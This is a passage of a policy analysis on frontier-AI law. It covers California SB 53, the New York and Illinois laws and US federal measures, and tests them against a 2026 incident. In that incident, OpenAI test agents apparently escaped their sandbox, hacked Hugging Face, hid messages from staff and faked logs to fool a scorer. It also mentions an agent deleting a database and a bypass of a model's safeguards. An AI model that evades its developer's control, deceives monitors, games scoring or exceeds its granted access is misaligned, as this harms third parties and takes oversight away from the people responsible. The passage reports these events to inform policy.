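The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The official thought Europe would have more influence over AI safety if it built its own AI, but that would take far longer than the current investigation.

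## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

EU lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is clearer because it covers the risks of developing and using a model as well as releasing it. SB 53 also gives a company's own safety framework legal force. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But all three states define a reportable incident so narrowly that, according to a California official, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

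### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model and trains none of its own has no duties under SB 53, regardless of the agent's capabilities.

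A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. The company must also explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The law doesn't set a level of safety that the model must meet. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

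The duty to comply gives the framework its force. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside testers will examine every model above a certain level of hacking ability. If it skips the tests for one model, the state can seek a penalty even if the model harms nobody. But if the company wrote only that it may consult outside testers where appropriate, it would have made almost no commitment that the state could enforce.

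The company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule for up to a month after the company adopts it.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions as far as secrecy and security allow and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks,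 unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They submit these summaries through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The EU's Code of Practice ties its main report to a model's release, so California may learn earlier about a model that a company uses only internally. However, Cal OES receives only the company's summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the model or demand the underlying test results.

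### Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

Very little of this reaches the public. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators and the governor may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. Since the reporting requirement covers few companies and few kinds of incident, the first yearly report could be very short.

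SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting the company to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

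If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can sue over violations of these rights and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An infrastructure engineer who happened to notice agents on the internet, as an OpenAI team did in May, might fall outside this protected group. California's general whistleblower law would still cover the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53.

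Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. Hugging Face could not use the law to recover its losses. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For the largest developers, the EU's maximum fine is far higher because it rises with turnover. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a company that repeatedly ignored its framework might owe much more than $1 million, but no court has yet had to decide this.

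### Was a report on Hugging Face due?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The text of SB 53 mostly supports him, although one part of the definition is harder to dismiss than public accounts suggest.

Reporting depends partly on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

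- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The agents gave no help with weapons, but they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and had also evaded OpenAI's control. Their conduct therefore fits the definition in two ways, but no injuries were reported and the known damage is far below $1 billion. A fall in a company's share value would not count towards that sum.

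The definition concerns risk, so the test could have been catastrophically risky even though it did little damage. One could argue that a far larger loss was foreseeable, because the agents were running without their usual restraints and could have chosen a more dangerous target than a platform for sharing models. But risk alone does not require a report. The company must have had a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines in four ways.

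**Access to model weights.** This part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, when this results in death or bodily injury. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Even if they could reach a frontier model's weights there, this part would not apply because nobody was hurt.

The law also covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the mass casualties or the $1 billion loss must actually have happened. A lawyer might argue that any harm from a sufficiently dangerous attack counts, but that reading is a stretch if the victim only had to rebuild some servers.

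**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. This limb again requires death or bodily injury, so it does not apply.

The remaining category covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This category requires no injury or minimum loss.

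Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reports evidence of deception: the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could fairly argue that some of the fake entries were meant for an automated scorer, and so would affect a test result and not a safety control. That argument would be weaker for anything that helped the agents hide from staff.

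California's AI law probably still covers an agent that deceives OpenAI during a hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

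The main obstacle to a duty to report is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. A coordinated escape by hundreds of agents is some evidence of greater risk, but the agents were looking for information about a scorer, and the statute uses "catastrophic" only for very large disasters. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report, though the opposite view is also defensible. Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the agents' behaviour in late August.

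If a report was due, and the incident counts as discovered on 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, the deadline was 3 August. OpenAI had already told the public on 21 July, so the state missed little basic information by not receiving a report. It might have missed more of the detail, given the limits on METR's investigation. The narrow definition matters most for incidents that a company does not disclose. Nothing known about the RubyGems attack, for example, would clearly have required a report in California.

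A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, but a law could require companies to report incidents smaller than a billion-dollar disaster without covering every incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch.

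Newsom's office replies that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to take up the definition of a critical safety incident separately, because it is not on the department's list.

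### An agent that deletes a database

A coding agent asked to tidy a folder might delete a company's customer database. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead to destructive commands. To reduce the problem, OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it left those edits alone.

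SB 53 would not require a report. The law counts intangible property such as the database, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. The deletion also injures no one. If the agent then lied to the customer about what it had done, that would not trigger a report either, because the law covers deception of the developer to subvert its controls. If a separate company sold the agent and only rented the model, that company would not be a frontier developer.

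Reporting every deleted database to an emergency office would make little sense. But SB 53 does nothing for the customer who loses one, and the state has no way to notice if the same model is deleting databases at hundreds of companies. Each loss counts as a separate incident, and the $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that a company had not kept its own safety commitments. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project,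 a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken state law.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

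This defence looks fragile given OpenAI's own system card. OpenAI was monitoring internal use, but it wrote that the monitoring did not operate in real time and would not be adequate for the safeguards report described in its framework. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards not being required. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It reported that a US government testing centre observed the model making meaningful progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This persistence on assigned tasks does not show that the model can plan sabotage, but it gives OpenAI little basis for ruling out autonomy.

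Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous. The Midas Project argues that, even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. The critics have the better case, because OpenAI conceded that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a High model, yet it clarified its meaning in a system card instead of amending the framework. It promised clearer wording in a future version but does not appear to have published one by early December.

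None of this proves a violation. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule on whether to read an unclear promise in the company's favour. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. California does not appear to have taken any public action over the release since then.

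The dispute returned in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when experts speaking to Fortune (2026) asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. An early ruling on the February complaint might have forced OpenAI to settle what its framework required before the break-in happened. California's later investigation of the break-in led to a lawsuit in November, too late to settle that question beforehand.

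### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both states use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed.

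| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
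| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The 72-hour deadline is an improvement for an incident that is still going on. A company that begins to suspect an incident on a Monday must report it by Thursday, even if its investigation is incomplete. But New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the faster deadline makes no difference to the Hugging Face case if that definition did not require the company to report it.

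New York's more promising addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, including on what companies disclose after an incident. The office may be able to ask for information about smaller escapes and break-ins without a new statute, though companies would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the law's definition. The largest developers will pay for the office. They must also file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, or risk a penalty of $1,000 a day.

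New York also requires a little more of the framework. It must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. Under California's law, the company can set its own alternative schedule for reports on internal use, but under New York's, the office must agree to it.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main departure from the other two laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it the first such requirement in a US state AI law. The bill bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer and forbids payments that depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require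 the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Unlike METR at OpenAI, an Illinois auditor would have a legal basis for requesting any records relevant to compliance, whatever their date.

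Such an audit might have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, since the auditor would have had to compare OpenAI's practice with its framework. But the auditor's findings could have come months after the release.

### "Trust but verify"

The best defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose enough for public authorities to check their claims.

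This has practical advantages. A company can change a test that no longer works without asking the legislature, but is still accountable for the rules it has published. Companies can also try different safeguards, so a state can learn which ones work before requiring any of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

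California relies much more on trust than on verification. Companies write the summaries the state receives, no one audits them, and very few incidents are reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, where those gaps will be a practical problem.

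In August, OpenAI too urged California to pass a stricter law than SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposal, but the gap in incident reporting exists regardless of the company's motives.

### When the company writes the rule

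Critics object that companies should not write the standards the state will judge them by. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the Midas Project's version of this argument, which compares SB 53 with financial auditing. Financial auditors check a company against accounting standards that an independent board writes and a federal regulator oversees, whereas under SB 53 the company would in effect choose its own rules. An audit could then find perfect compliance with an empty framework and show very little about safety.

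Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and later joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of prescribed standards is a strength, because policymakers cannot yet say which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details. The government could instead set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out the methods. Neither legislators nor the company under review would then make the technical decisions, but no such system exists for frontier AI.

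A company can also weaken its framework by amending an inconvenient promise, publishing a reason and complying with the new version. The duty to explain the change makes it harder to do quietly and gives critics and customers something to respond to. But it does not let the state reject a bad reason, and companies with strong commercial incentives to release a model will usually be able to offer some justification.

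The most worrying possibility is that companies will promise less because SB 53 makes their promises enforceable. Numerical thresholds are especially risky for them. In 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. A large developer that did this today could face a penalty, and its lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing such a clear limit again.

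Anthropic's conduct fits this concern. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The timing suggests liability influenced what Anthropic put in the legal version, though a company might also want a separate policy it can experiment with. OpenAI now also has a separate document for its legal duties.

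The separation may not fully protect the companies. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow any such document it publishes, whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the official framework. Both arguments are untested, and pressing them too hard might lead companies to publish fewer voluntary documents.

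SB 53 therefore works best where a company has already made a precise promise and cannot easily withdraw it. Minimum requirements would give companies less reason to be vague, because they could not escape a duty by leaving it out of their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring every signatory to assess the risks of hacking and loss of control. A state could similarly require companies to use monitoring whenever they test a model's hacking ability with its usual restraints removed, while letting them choose the monitoring system.

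## US federal policy on frontier models

The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models, and in September six AI companies signed a short safety pledge at the White House. The federal government has also forced a company to take two frontier models off the market, which neither California nor the EU has done. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands.

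### The June executive order

Trump's executive order on AI testing grew out of Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Trump cancelled one planned signing because he worried the order would be too burdensome, according to Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. He signed a revised version on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days with each model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

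*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order does not specify how to choose those partners. It states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

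The tests measure hacking, so they would probably have identified the models that broke into Hugging Face. But the access period comes before a release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. The order mentions AI agents only where it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That passage is about criminals who use agents as tools, so it applies poorly to a company that loses control of its own test.

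An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the EU's AI Office, which waited months for access to Mythos.

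The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The department's work on standards for agents is also voluntary.

### Four promises and six signatures

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA. The table paraphrases the accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and adds an example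 of a breach for each promise.

| Promise | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Leaving a known fault in place |
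| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hiring nobody, or someone with a stake in the company |
| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the internal and external reports | Keeping the reports from the committee |

The clause on hacking is clearly about agents, although the quoted promises do not mention them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects the clause to companies now attaching frontier models to software tools and whole computer environments. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the clause followed disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that their models had reached beyond test environments.

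For outsiders, the clause is better than anything in the three leading companies' voluntary frameworks. It has no capability threshold or minimum loss, so it would cover even a break-in whose victim lost only an afternoon of work. It also covers unreleased models. However, it would not clearly cover an agent that deletes a customer's database using access the customer gave it, because the access was intended.

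The promises about oversight are less demanding. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and it did not stop the July attack. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee. None of the four promises requires the company to publish those findings or sets a start date.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord addresses companies "training and deploying frontier models". Many companies that sell agents deploy these models but do not train them. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy frontier models than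 train them, and that it is unclear whether those companies will adopt the accord.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. That could fix the problem of each company choosing its own test, but Crowell & Moring warns that it may raise antitrust concerns. Customers have already sued several of the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

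Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still make parts of it legally binding, because the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Cato Institute and others have raised this possibility.

The FTC would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what the customer bought or did. It would not need to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

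Suppose a signatory tells business customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, but it has hired no auditor. This would be a fairly ordinary deception case. The statement is false when the company makes it, the FTC can confirm this by demanding documents, and a bank choosing between two agents might well care about the audit.

A deception case over a break-in is much harder to make. The company promised to ensure that its models do not hack, and one did, but breaking a promise about the future isn't automatically deceptive. The company could use its monitoring records to argue that it meant what it said, and could also argue that no reasonable customer expects perfect security. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that the company kept advertising its controls while staff knew they did not work. Even then, the hacked business may not be one of the deceived customers.

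The penalties are also weak. In a first case under the general ban on deception, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek civil penalties only if the company violates that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest route to recovering money for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A company could escape future liability by making vaguer promises. SB 53 creates the same incentive, but it also requires companies to publish a framework, which the ban on deception does not.

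The FTC could still sue one of the six signatories, but that would be surprising because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced this group, which has four leaders, on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department restricted access to two frontier models without it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could ensure compliance only by switching off both models for every customer.

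The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* traces the finding to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said that the flaws the model found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, thought such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

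Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these "and future models". The government thus gained some influence over Anthropic's later releases that Congress had never voted to give it.

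On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion as the Center, calling the arrangement a licensing system in disguise.

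An article in Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits for AI models unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Commerce relied on an existing statute, export law. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether export law can be used this way.

Commerce took the models off the market in an evening, while the AI Office spent more than three months asking OpenAI and Anthropic questions. But nobody could have planned for Commerce's action. Cato notes that the White House had not previously treated export controls as a tool for this purpose. A company can work out its obligations from SB 53, but it would have concluded from the June order that the government could only make requests. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions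 in particular companies without clear rules.

Unclear rules also leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election, and refuses the Democrats. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the public could not tell whether such decisions were legitimate if the framework behind them was unpublished.

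De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable and suggests borrowing an approach from export rules for encryption. Those rules have long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With a similar public measure for AI, developers would know whether to expect a review, but the classified tests would stay secret.

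Even with better rules, export controls would be a poor way to deal with runaway agents, because they restrict who may receive a technology. The OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so a ban on foreign users would have left it running in the same test.

### The bills in Congress

Several bipartisan bills would create duties specific to frontier AI, but none had become law by late November, according to a summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Together, they would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before deployment, and provide ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

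The FRONTIER Act includes many of the principles in the White House accord and the state laws, such as internal risk management and third-party evaluation. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is stricter on one point, because it would let federal and state regulators update the requirements for companies' safety frameworks as well as enforce them. This would answer the complaint that SB 53 lets companies write their own rules.

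All of these need a standard for auditors to apply, and there is no settled standard for containing thousands of agents during a hacking test. A regulator who writes one in 2027 may require the methods that failed in 2026. That risk is a good reason to let regulators revise the standard often, but a weaker reason to have no standard, since some of the failures were basic, such as letting a run continue after a security alert.

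The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The Act's effect would depend largely on how "serious" is defined, as is true of the rules in California and the EU. Notifying Congress would not by itself establish what happened. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI wants mandatory reports combined with the power to investigate, more visibility into companies' internal use of models, and a government response prepared before the next major incident.

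A power to shut models down has less support. CSIS found that the kill switch was among the most controversial parts of California's failed SB 1047, and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has one. After June, the most serious worry is who would control the switch. The Center for American Progress sees the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. The center would allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Those conditions seem right, because an order can take effect at once and a judge can review it within days.

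### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On the night of the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier companies, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

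This plan would cover models during development, which is when the agents of 2026 caused their damage. An evaluator based at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board from the team that found it.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that an established company asks for rules because it can afford to follow them and its smaller competitors can't. This deserves to be taken seriously because a company the size of Anthropic can host evaluators and pay for tests much more easily than a start-up can, and its staff know enough to shape the rules as officials write them.

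The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Testing costs would hurt small developers if the law covered them, but a revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 would exempt most of them. The waiting period would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, so a leading company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to lobby for it. Regulatory capture is a greater danger in details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether a company can veto what they publish.

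The first administration to hold the power to block training would be the one that gave no specific reason for the June directive affecting Anthropic. A statute could require reasons and allow appeals, but a court would have trouble second-guessing officials who said a training run was dangerous and the evidence was secret.

### Hadfield's registry

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments first need to know which models exist. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she revives a proposal she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. Developers would have to register a frontier model before deploying it in the country. They would confidentially tell the government the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, which safety tests they had run, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks.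 The model would not have to pass any test. China already has registries for algorithms and chatbots, but the US has none for AI.

Under Hadfield's scheme, customers would do much of the enforcement. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as banks must check that a business is properly registered before opening an account for it. Developers, including those based abroad, would then have to register to find customers. The government could also halt a model by suspending its registration, which could take effect almost immediately if software checked the model's status each time a company called on it.

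This is a more orderly version of what Commerce did in June, and it has some of the same dangers. Suspending a model could disable the software that hospitals and airlines had built on it. The registry applies to developers who want to deploy a model, so it might also miss research models that stay inside a company, as in the 2026 incidents. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model only for its own use should have to check that the model is registered.

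Her separate proposal, a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents, addresses the problem more directly. She compares registering AI models to registering cars, which carry a unique number. With a reliable identifier, RubyGems could have known whom to call on the first day the malicious packages arrived in May. But an agent trying to get around restrictions has a reason to hide its number, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs. Identification would therefore work best if websites refused unidentified agents, and to do that they would need a way to tell agents from people.

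### Overriding state law

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state rules than on writing its own. In 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. That July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

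None of this has displaced the three state laws. A president can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as the December order, and Illinois passed its law seven months later.

The case for a single federal rule is respectable. Dean Ball, replying to Trahan, argued that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and that national security is a federal responsibility. A model trained in one state can be sold in all fifty the same day. CSIS, however, argues that the states have been useful test beds and that federal legislators should learn from what they tried. It finds four duties that recur across state, EU and industry frameworks: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

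Congress could easily base a federal law on those four, but the states would be worse off if the law stopped there. Overriding the state laws would remove the incident-reporting deadlines and Illinois' annual audit, the parts that let outsiders check what a company says about itself. Federal override makes sense only if Congress replaces those duties with something at least as strong.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The newsletter Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

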